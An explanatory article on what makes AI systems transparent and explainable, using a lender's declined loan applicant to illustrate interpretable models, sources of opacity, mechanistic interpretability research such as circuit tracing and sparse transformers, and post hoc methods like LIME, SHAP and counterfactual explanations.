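# What determines whether an AI system can be made transparent and explainable

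## What it means for an AI system to be transparent or explainable

An AI system is transparent to the extent that the people who need information about how it was built, how it works and how it is used can get that information. It is explainable to the extent that someone can account for its behaviour, or for one of its outputs, in terms a given person can understand. The research field of explainable AI, or XAI, develops methods for producing such accounts. The European Union has also written rights to an explanation into its laws on data protection, consumer credit and AI. Górski (2026) traces this development for credit scoring in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*.

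### A declined loan application

Suppose a lender uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications. The model calculates a single score from input variables, called features, such as the applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income). The lender declines anyone who scores below a cut-off. One applicant scores below it and receives a refusal letter.

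At least four people may now have questions.

| Person | Question |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the lender turn me down, and what could I change to get a different answer? |
| Loan officer | Is the model's recommendation sound for this applicant, or should I override it? |
| Auditor | Does the model treat applicants lawfully across all the cases it scores? |
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and how can I improve it? |

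In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) at IBM Research examined a similar loan case and chose a different kind of explanation for each person. The loan officer looks at past customers who resemble the applicant. The applicant gets a short list of factors to change. A bank executive, who cares about the model's general behaviour, gets a simpler model that approximates the real one.

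These answers are not interchangeable. Knowing that a lower card balance would have changed the result doesn't help an applicant determine whether the model scores women lower than men with the same finances, which the auditor may need to know. The applicant, in turn, could not use the auditor's statistics to work out which debt to pay off.

Users' questions about an AI system can go beyond how the model works. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes interviews with 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications and lists more than 50 questions that users ask. These cover a system's data, its performance and the scope of its output, as well as its internal logic.

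### Terms

The field has not settled on definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), associates transparency with what happened in a system, explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why it made that decision and what the result means to the user. Practitioners often use "interpretability" differently. In 10 of the 15 interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), it meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability. *GFGE* (Zhong, October 2026) found that some authors still distinguish between the two words while others use them interchangeably. It is least confusing to use "explainability" as the broad term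 and keep "interpretable" for a kind of model.

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such models as constrained: a designer might keep the number of features small, or require that the score never fall as income rises. PyKale's *System transparency*, a page of course material on machine learning, gives about the smallest possible example, a credit score that depends on weekly income alone:

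score = 200 + 0.5 × weekly income in pounds

Anyone who can do the arithmetic can see what this model uses and how. If the lender's cut-off were 600, an applicant on £700 a week would score 550 and would need another £100 a week to pass. When a model has many interacting features, a developer can usually still list the inputs but may not be able to work out from the formula how they combine.

In that situation people turn to post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Some methods fit a simpler stand-in model to the original's outputs. Others use feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to an output. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, derives these numbers from game theory. For the declined applicant, an attribution might show that the debt-to-income ratio lowered the score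 by 40 points and income raised it by 15.

A separate explanation of a black-box model can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Rudin argues that no separate explanation can be perfectly faithful, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a declined applicant cannot tell which group their case is in.

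A stand-in that always gave the same output as the original model could still be unfaithful, because it might compute that output differently. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, an explanation model could use race to reproduce the predictions fairly well and then wrongly show race as the reason. A lender's explanation tool could similarly list the applicant's neighbourhood as a reason when the model had used only income and debts.

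Rudin's argument rules out a separate explanation that is right everywhere, but one could still be right about a particular refusal. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) expect researchers to find a counterexample to almost any explanation method, and propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, since anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg are equally skeptical of models whose designers call them interpretable. Some researchers had taken attention, a component of language models that weights parts of the input, to be a built-in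 explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Faithfulness remains difficult to test because researchers cannot observe a complex model's decision process directly. They rely instead on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validation as an open problem.

### One output, the whole model and the decision

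A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for the behaviour of the whole model. In the one-line formula above, the global explanation is that each extra pound of weekly income adds half a point, and the local explanation is that this applicant fell 50 points short. Here the local explanation follows from the global one by arithmetic.

In a more complex model, the factors that matter most overall can differ from those that decide a particular case. Górski gives the example of a credit model in which income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decides one applicant's case. A lender that sent this applicant the overall weights would describe the model accurately but mislead the applicant about what to fix. An auditor has the opposite problem, because an accurate explanation of one refusal is poor evidence about thousands of others.

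Both kinds of explanation concern the model, but the model was only one part of the decision to decline the loan. Someone at the lender chose the cut-off. The lender may also have a rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy whatever their score, or a loan officer may have had the power to override the model and chosen not to. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) make the same point about recruitment, where a rejected candidate who asks why is asking about a process that includes the algorithm. They warn against the "framing trap", earlier researchers' name for the mistake of inferring how a whole system behaves from the properties of one component. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would not help an applicant excluded by the bankruptcy rule.

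In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes two types of explanation. Outcome-based explanations clarify a particular result, while process-based explanations show that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly. If a staff member made the final judgement with the model's help, the organisation also has to explain how and why that person reached it.

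Górski goes further and argues that lenders should not give consumers technical explanations. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the rules that apply and an argument connecting them, not a description of brain activity, and Górski wants lenders to do the same. A small study, *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), lends this some support. It collected nine valid questionnaires and six interviews from legal experts who were shown several explanations of a bank's automated credit decisions. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and judged their legal adequacy largely by whether they would help a person exercise their rights.

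But a lender can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with what produced the refusal. For this reason, Brännström and colleagues insist that an explanation accurately describe the underlying process. An applicant who suspects that the lender used the wrong income figure needs to know what went into the score, while one who accepts the figures but disputes the rule needs the justification.

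### Sources of opacity

Opacity, the lack of transparency, can have quite different causes. In a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell distinguished three.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle to transparency. A lender, for example, or the company that sold it the model, may keep even a one-line scoring formula confidential to protect its business or to stop applicants from gaming the formula.

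Even when nothing about a model is secret, it can be opaque to people who lack technical literacy. If the lender published the model's code, most applicants could not read it. This kind of opacity depends on who is trying to understand the model, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes that in its definition of a black box, which lists developers, subject experts and ordinary users as people to whom a model may be opaque.

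Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and form of machine learning. A model that optimises over a very large number of variables at once does not reach its score through steps that resemble human reasoning, so a developer with full access and the relevant skills may still be unable to say why this applicant scored 550.

The remedy for opacity depends on its cause, as *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) also argues. If a system is opaque because it is kept secret, disclosure solves the problem. Disclosure does little for an applicant who cannot read code and needs a plain-language account, and it does nothing for a developer who already has the model but cannot follow it. That developer needs a simpler model or a good post hoc explanation method.

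In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel leaves aside secrecy and technical illiteracy and asks what skilled people with access to a system can still fail to know. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Machine learning complicates this because it involves both a learning procedure and the rule that procedure produces. The lender's developer chose the training procedure and knows it well, but may have only a vague idea of the scoring rule it produced.

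Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. A scoring rule can be sensible on paper while the software that implements it treats a blank income field as zero. Errors like this can go unnoticed for a long time, even in widely used programs. Creel describes cosmologists who ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors previously unknown to their field.

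Run transparency is knowledge of one particular execution, including the hardware and the data. For the declined applicant, this means knowing which version of the model ran that day and which figures it received, perhaps including a debt the applicant had already repaid. Creel also includes problems with how people collected the data. Risk scores for reoffending often rely on past arrests, and where police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct, the scores are skewed in the same way. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this skew.

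Creel argues that a system can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. A log of the applicant's run could show the wrong debt figure without showing how the model weighs debts. An engineer can trace every calculation in a small neural network and still not understand why it classifies cases as it does. Creel concludes that people can often get the kind of transparency their task requires even when full transparency is out of reach, as with the applicant with the repaid debt, who needs only the log.

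### What the answers depend on

Several determinants affect whether the applicant, the loan officer, the auditor and the developer get their answers. A determinant is a property of the model, the data or the organisations involved that makes explanation or transparency easier, harder or impossible. The model's form and size limit how much anyone can understand by reading it directly. When direct reading fails, the explanation method affects how faithfully a substitute explanation reflects the model. The score also depends on data about past loans and the applicant, and the lender can trace an error in those data only if someone recorded where they came from.

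If the lender bought its model, the supply chain also matters, because the company that developed the model (the provider) may have information that the lender (the deployer) never receives. The lender's procedures determine whether anyone records the inputs, the model version and the loan officer's reasons. Incentives and law then affect how much the lender and the provider disclose to the applicant or the auditor.

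## How the type and size of a model limit what can be read from it

The lender could have scored its applicants with almost any kind of model, from a one-page table of points to a large language model. A developer could in principle print out the arithmetic behind any of them, but the models differ in how much of it a person can keep in mind and in whether the intermediate numbers stand for anything people have a word for.

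### From a points table to a language model

A points-based score adds up a few whole numbers. Suppose the lender's score starts at 480, the cut-off is 600, and applicants gain points as follows.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Weekly income | Under £400: 0. From £400 to £799: 40. £800 or more: 80. |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Over 35%: 0. From 20% to 35%: 50. Under 20%: 90. |
| Missed payments in the past two years | Two or more: 0. One: 30. None: 60. |

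The declined applicant earns £700 a week, has a debt-to-income ratio of 42% and has missed one payment. The score is 480 + 40 + 0 + 30 = 550.

The applicant can also work out from the table what would help. A clean payment record would bring the score to 580, which is still too low. Getting the ratio down to 35% would bring it to exactly 600, and on this income that means cutting monthly debt payments by about £212. A raise to £840 a week would bring the score to 640, because the applicant would gain 40 points for income and another 50 for the ratio, since the same debts would then be 35% of income. Someone who looked only at the income row would miss the second gain, because the table scores income and the ratio separately even though a raise changes both.

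The table gives no reason for drawing the line at 35%. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning such rules from data, warns that they may reflect bias, measurement errors or quirks of the sample, and that nobody should treat them as causal thresholds without expert checking. An applicant who lowers the ratio from 36% to 35% gains 50 points without becoming much more likely to repay.

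A short decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests instead of adding points. The lender's tree might test whether the debt-to-income ratio is above 35% and then, only if it is, whether the applicant has missed a payment. The declined applicant meets both conditions and can see both reasons. Trees handle interactions between factors easily. In this one, a missed payment counts only against people with heavy debts. A tree that applies three tests to each applicant has up to 8 endpoints, and one that applies ten has up to 1,024. Ten tests are still few enough to explain one refusal, but an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats everyone has to check up to 1,024 endpoints.

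A generalised additive model, or GAM, keeps the sum and replaces each row of points with a curve:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(missed payments) + …

The training procedure uses past loans to fit a curve for each feature, which a person can plot. The curve for the debt ratio might fall gently until the ratio reaches 30% and then drop steeply. A reader can study the curves one at a time because a given income adds the same amount whatever the applicant owes. If the data show that income matters more for people with large debts, the developer can add a term for that pair of features, which a person can read as a contour map. A model with 20 features has 20 curves to read and could have up to 190 of these pair terms as well.

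These maps can be unreadable in practice. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that the surfaces learned by standard methods have irregular contours and sharp local jumps, so practitioners cannot check them against their knowledge of the field. Koike's method allows each pair only one smooth hump, a lopsided bell curve in two dimensions. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. A lender that bought an "interpretable" additive model would therefore still need to check that its plots are readable before promising anyone an explanation.

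Many of the most accurate models for tables of data are large ensembles of trees. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) observes that a person can read any single tree, but the ensemble's prediction comes from the interaction of many. If the lender used 500 trees and an applicant passed through six questions in each, the score of 550 would be the sum of 500 numbers reached through 3,000 questions. Each step is easy to follow, but the debt ratio may appear in hundreds of trees, with different thresholds and after different earlier questions, so no single curve shows its effect. People usually use an attribution method such as SHAP instead of reading the trees.

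A question in a tree is at least about something, such as debt or income. The internal units of a neural network come with no such labels. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

In a common type of neural network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The next layer does the same with the results. Because of the zeros, a unit may respond to extra income for one applicant and ignore it for another. Even a small network with 20 input features and two layers of 64 units has 5,569 adjustable numbers. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) notes that what a network learns to represent may not match any concept people have.

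A large language model has all these problems at a much greater scale. If the lender pastes the application into a prompt and asks for a recommendation, the model processes the text with billions of weights, and a single unit may take part in several unrelated tasks. Researchers call such units polysemantic. One suspected cause is that models represent more concepts than they have units, so not every concept can have its own unit (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

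Chance can also affect a language model's output. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it often draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "decline" has a probability of 70% and "approve" 30%, about three in ten identical applications will be recommended for approval and the rest for rejection. Chance would then be part of the reason an applicant was turned down. The lender can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but that doesn't explain why the model gave "decline" a probability of 70%.

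### Whether accuracy costs interpretability

A lender would have little reason to use 500 trees if a points table were just as accurate, but many people assume it cannot be. *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats an older claim that accurate prediction usually takes sophisticated methods, and *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram of the supposed trade-off between interpretability and performance.

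Rudin challenged this assumption in a 2019 journal article on black-box models, arguing that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data are a properly prepared table of meaningful features. Preparation takes several rounds, and between rounds an analyst who can read the model spots mistakes that would otherwise remain. In Rudin's best-known example, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. Rudin also argued on statistical grounds that a dataset of limited size usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large collection of models probably includes a simple one.

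Recent comparisons on tabular data support Rudin in part. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tables, which would not happen if accuracy simply rose with complexity. It also reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets. But boosted trees are not readable either, and a benchmark review in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) describes tree ensembles as the strongest general-purpose choice. The review also reports that TabPFN had the best accuracy on small and medium-sized datasets, which may matter to a small lender. TabPFN is a pre-trained transformer, the same kind of network as a language model.

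Interpretable models also differ in performance and training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Two did best on regression tasks, where the model predicts a quantity: explainable boosting machines, which are additive models whose curves come from boosted trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Results were less predictable for classification, such as when a lender separates likely payers from likely defaulters. Methods that search for the sparsest possible model took significantly longer to train.

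For a loan model with a dozen well-understood features, choosing a readable model probably reduces accuracy only slightly and may not reduce it at all. The lender can check this by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and comparing their errors.

No such swap is available for text. Deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful, and no existing points table can process a letter from an applicant's employer. OpenAI researchers made the best measurement of how much extra computation readable language models need. They trained small transformers to have simple internals, which took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

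### Tracing circuits in an ordinary language model

A language model can write out reasoning along with its answer, but that text is also an output and may not match the computation behind the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read the computation itself by looking for circuits, which are small sets of connected internal parts that together produce a behaviour.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that replaces a language model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with something easier to read. MLPs process the information at each position in the text. They alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions.

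Researchers begin by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. At each layer ℓ it reads the model's internal state x and produces a long list of activations a, nearly all of them zero. It then uses the activations from that layer and all earlier ones to reconstruct the MLP's output y:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y plus a penalty on active entries. The penalty leads many entries to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers also call these entries features, but "internal features" is clearer where income and debt are called features too. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million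 internal features, of which about 235 were active for a given token.

The transcoder then replaces the MLPs, producing a rough copy of the original model called a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt more exactly, researchers copy the original's attention patterns and add error terms that correct the transcoder's errors. These changes guarantee that the output matches the original's, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

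With attention held fixed, the influence of one internal feature s on another, t, is a simple product of how active s is and the weight between them:

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

The input to t is the sum of these products, so for this one prompt each internal feature has something like its own points table. But there are so many tables that they are hard to read. Even for a short prompt, the full graph of influences can have millions of connections. Pruning removes about nine in ten of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly a fifth, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers label the internal features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

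The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, along with a more direct shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model identifies the state as a step towards naming the capital.

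Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they write that even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Error terms account for some of what they missed. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back through internal features to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. One layer after an intervention, the replacement model's response resembled the original model's, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

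Attention further limits what the method can explain. The method copies attention patterns without explaining them, so it fails when the answer depends mainly on them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The method's graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to the correct option, but left out how the model had identified that option as correct. The same problem might well arise with a prompt that asked the model to choose between (A) approve and (B) decline.

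Researchers can also mislabel a model's internal features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the sum while others look up that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Researchers could check their labels for these features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled numerous features when they relied on example texts alone. Labels for an idea like "unreliable borrower" can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of cases.

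The approach takes a moderate amount of computing by industry standards. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. A person then needs considerable time to understand each graph. Researchers outside Anthropic have also used the approach. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by a group that included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode.

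Other methods look for the circuit behind a whole task instead of a single prompt. They switch parts of the model off, or replace their activations with those from a different input, and check whether the behaviour changes. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour with everything else disabled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. This figure is not comparable with the quarter of prompts above, which measures how often researchers learned something worth knowing. The unexplained variance could matter, because the survey notes that parts outside the circuit may handle edge cases, and a declined applicant's case may be one of those.

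### Training language models to be readable

If a trained network is too hard to interpret, developers can try to train one that is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections and little capacity to serve unrelated functions.

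They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as many units as it could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well overall.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit signals that a quotation mark has opened the text and another signals which type it was. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This circuit completely explains how the model does the task almost perfectly, in more detail than circuit tracing provides.

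A second circuit shows how such an account can be used to predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. In a very long list the average gets diluted, so the model should close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the full model failed as expected. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Similar knowledge of a credit model would let a lender's developer predict, before anyone applies, which applicants the model will get wrong.

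On these tasks the circuits account for nearly all the behaviour. When the researchers froze every unit outside a circuit at its average value, the model still performed the task. When they disabled only the circuit, performance collapsed. But the tasks were tiny, and the three circuits that people interpreted by hand were ones that looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

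The main obstacle is scale. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way because sparse models use computation inefficiently. They also could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that Barez and colleagues still describe as a challenge a year later. Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changing a readable unit in the sparse model causes a corresponding change in the dense model. This worked in preliminary tests on two of the simple tasks.

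Work in 2026 has studied the small models more closely and tried other kinds of sparsity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones had an identifiable role, which was not true of dense models. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Draye and colleagues that makes attention sparse instead of the weights, so that each part of an attention layer uses only a few tokens. Developers can apply it to an already trained language model with little loss of performance, and circuit tracing then produces simpler graphs. This takes far less compute than training a sparse model from scratch, but it makes only one part of the network easier to read.

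### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when a small circuit reproduces a behaviour perfectly, a different circuit may do so too. Suppose a lender wants to flag joint applications in which exactly one of the two people has defaulted before. A network could compute this as "at least one has defaulted, and not both". It could also compute it as "the first has and the second has not, or the second has and the first has not". Both methods give the right answer in all four possible cases, but only the first checks whether both people have defaulted.

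Logicians call this function exclusive or, or XOR. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute it. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which was small enough to list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations of its units as logical steps, all consistent with the activations. That makes more than 45,000 explanations for a function with four possible inputs.

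They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each procedure predicted. Both procedures fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. This result is more worrying because researchers usually use interventions to confirm a circuit.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had a unique explanation of this kind. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest circuit still did not leave a single explanation, because several were equally simple.

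These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but they say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Bigger models show signs of a related difficulty. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuit researchers discover can change substantially when they swap their test examples for equivalent ones, and earlier work on transformers found the same when researchers reworded the prompts. Weak search methods could explain this, but so could the existence of many circuits that fit.

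How much this matters depends on the question. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control what a network does. A developer looking for inputs that will cause mistakes could use any circuit that predicts them. An auditor might instead ask whether a credit-scoring network infers an applicant's sex from the other features as an intermediate step. Two circuits that both pass every test could lead the auditor to opposite answers.

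## Explanations produced by separate tools or by the model itself

Several post hoc methods can explain a model's output to a lender that cannot interpret the model's internal workings, as long as the lender can run it repeatedly. These methods change details in a loan application, record how the output changes, and build an explanation from the results. If the model is a language model, the lender can also ask it to write out its reasoning.

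### LIME: a simple model fitted around one applicant

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains a single output by approximating the complex model in a small region around that case. It would explain the decision on the declined applicant, who has £700 a week and a debt ratio of 42%, as follows.

1. The software invents a large number of similar applicants, such as one with £680 a week and a ratio of 44%.
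2. The lender's model scores each of them.
3. The software gives each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble the real one.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted scores. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, write the fitting step as

g* = argmin Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²)

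Here f is the lender's model, g is the simple formula, x is the real applicant and z is an invented one. Ω is a penalty that keeps the formula short, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

The choice of σ can change the explanation. In the points table from the previous section, everyone who earns between £400 and £799 gets the same 40 points for income. If σ is so small that only incomes close to £700 count for much, LIME will give income a coefficient near zero. With a larger σ, incomes over £800 also count, and the coefficient is positive. Both results describe the table correctly at their own scale, but an applicant who receives only one can't know that.

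LIME also generates its invented applicants at random, so two runs on the same case can give different coefficients. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how explanations of 120 cases change when developers group numerical features into bins. With five or more bins, the grouping changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME did. The top-ranked features stayed the same throughout, so the random variation matters most for a lender that wants to report the fourth or fifth reason for a refusal.

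### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP uses a method from game theory for fairly dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for this applicant and its average prediction.

Suppose the lender's model predicts the risk of default from only income and the debt ratio. SHAP has to calculate what the model would predict if it had only some of this information.

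| What the model knows | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.35 |
| Debt ratio only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Income adds 0.15 to the risk if the model learns it first, but 0.30 if the model already knows the debt ratio. The Shapley value is the average over all the orders in which the model could learn the features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

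The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include feature i. The number of features is n, and v(S) is the model's prediction using only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this share is one half for each S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S.

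Income: ½ (0.35 − 0.20) + ½ (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.225

Debt ratio: ½ (0.30 − 0.20) + ½ (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.175

The two values add up to 0.40, which is exactly the gap between this applicant's risk and the average of 0.20.

The averaging loses some information. If the two effects added up, the applicant's risk would be 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45. The remaining 0.15 comes from the combination of this income with these debts, and SHAP assigns half of it to each feature. A model without this interaction could produce the same two SHAP values, so the applicant cannot tell from them that fixing either problem would also remove the extra risk from the combination.

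The answer also depends on the baseline, the group that supplies the average. Suppose the lender compares the applicant only with people it approved, most of whom have low debts. The four risks in the table might then be 0.10, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.60. Income would get ½ (0.08) + ½ (0.32) = 0.20, and the debt ratio would get ½ (0.18) + ½ (0.42) = 0.30. The model and the applicant haven't changed, but the main reason for the refusal is now debt instead of income. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why this person looks riskier than the average applicant, and the second explains why they look riskier than the people who got loans.

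*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such choices and argues that anyone who reports an attribution should also report the assumptions behind it. Another of these assumptions concerns how to simulate withholding a feature from the model. The software can keep the applicant's income and fill in debt ratios from everyone in the baseline group, or it can use only debt ratios typical of people with that income. The two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

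The full calculation quickly becomes slow as features are added, because a model with just 20 features has 1,048,576 possible sets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a fast exact method exists for ensembles of trees. For other models, a version called KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets.

### Counterfactuals: the change that would have altered the result

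A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant who would have got a different decision. For an applicant x, the method searches for the x′ that minimizes ‖x′ − x‖ while receiving a different decision. For the declined applicant, one counterfactual under the points table is the same person with a debt ratio of 35%.

A counterfactual explanation has an advantage over LIME and SHAP because the lender can check it by running the model on x′. If the model approves x′, the explanation is right about the output, regardless of how the model computed it.

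Finding the closest x′ is difficult because pounds of income and percentage points of debt ratio have no natural common scale. The developer has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether the applicant hears about earnings or debts. Most methods also search by trial and improvement, and return a close alternative instead of the closest. Some consider only changes a person could make, which excludes becoming older.

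A method that changes features separately can also mislead. If it raises the applicant's income but leaves the debt ratio at 42%, the score never gets above 590, which wrongly implies that no raise would be enough. A raise also lowers the ratio, so £840 a week would be enough.

### How researchers test attributions

The true contribution of each feature in a real credit model is unknown, so researchers sometimes build artificial data for which they can calculate it. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) did this at Credit Karma, a consumer finance company. Each dataset had 5,000 rows and 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset, applied several attribution methods to the network, and compared their results with the contributions in the formula that generated the data.

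| Artificial task | Method | Rank correlation with the true contributions | Attribution given to noise features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | LIME | 0.70 | 17% |
| Linear | SHAP | 0.64 | 16% |
| Nonlinear, few features | LIME | 0.36 | 62% |
| Nonlinear, few features | SHAP | 0.51 | 41% |
| Interactions | LIME | 0.23 | 63% |
| Interactions | SHAP | 0.47 | 50% |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match. LIME fits a straight line, so it does well when the underlying relationship is linear and poorly when features interact. Katakam's method had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it on the two nonlinear tasks, where the "true" contributions came from a formula much like its own.

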